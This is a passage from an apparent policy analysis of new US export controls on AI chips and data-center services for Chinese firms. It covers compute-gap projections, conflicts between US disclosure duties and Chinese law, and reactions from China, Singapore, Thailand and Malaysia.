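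Serving Chinese users already takes up much of China's supply of AI chips. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, and Huxiu says that such demand is taking chips away from training, slowing the release of top models and raising API prices. Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscribers three days after it released K3 because its clusters were nearly full. Training runs moved back from Malaysia will have to compete for the same chips.

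In Rhodium Group's model, the computing installed in the United States in 2027 is 6 times what is available to Chinese firms, and strict American enforcement raises that to 12 times. The strict scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licenses for China, so the rule on renting accounts for only part of the increase. By 2030, the gap is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. This range suggests that Chinese chip production will eventually matter more than access to data centers in Johor, though 2030 is a long way off for a developer planning its next model. A more immediate difficulty, reported in The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, is that American AI companies are also cracking down on methods that Chinese developers have used to build their models.

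### Disclosure duties and Chinese law

American suppliers and foreign data center operators now have to ask Chinese customers who owns them and how much computing power they will use. Huxiu reports that if a data center cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign, which may count as knowledge of a forbidden use.

Chinese law may sometimes make it difficult to answer. The Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without Chinese approval. Giving a landlord in Johor a list of shareholders should rarely be a problem. Giving BIS the technical records it requests for a license application could be, especially if they describe an unpublished training method that the revised catalogue would restrict. The developer might then need a Chinese export license to complete its US application.

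Landlords could also face conflicting American and Chinese laws. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue organizations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Chinese tenant that lost access to chips because of the American rule might sue a landlord with assets in China. No such lawsuit over a data center is known, and it is uncertain whether a Chinese court would treat an export control as a discriminatory measure under the law.

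### Reactions in Beijing and Southeast Asia

On 17 November, two days before the US rule took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's October draft can't have been a response to the published US rule, which came a month later.

The host countries have reasons to cooperate with Washington. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export control system. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the new controls. Thailand has planned data centers worth 750 billion baht. Its direct exposure is limited, but Thailand Business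 News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) warns that limits on serving Chinese companies could still slow the expansion. Malaysia probably has more at stake than either, because ByteDance and other Chinese tenants helped fill Johor's data centers. The operators there now need American licenses both to keep the largest of those tenants and to buy new chips for anyone else.
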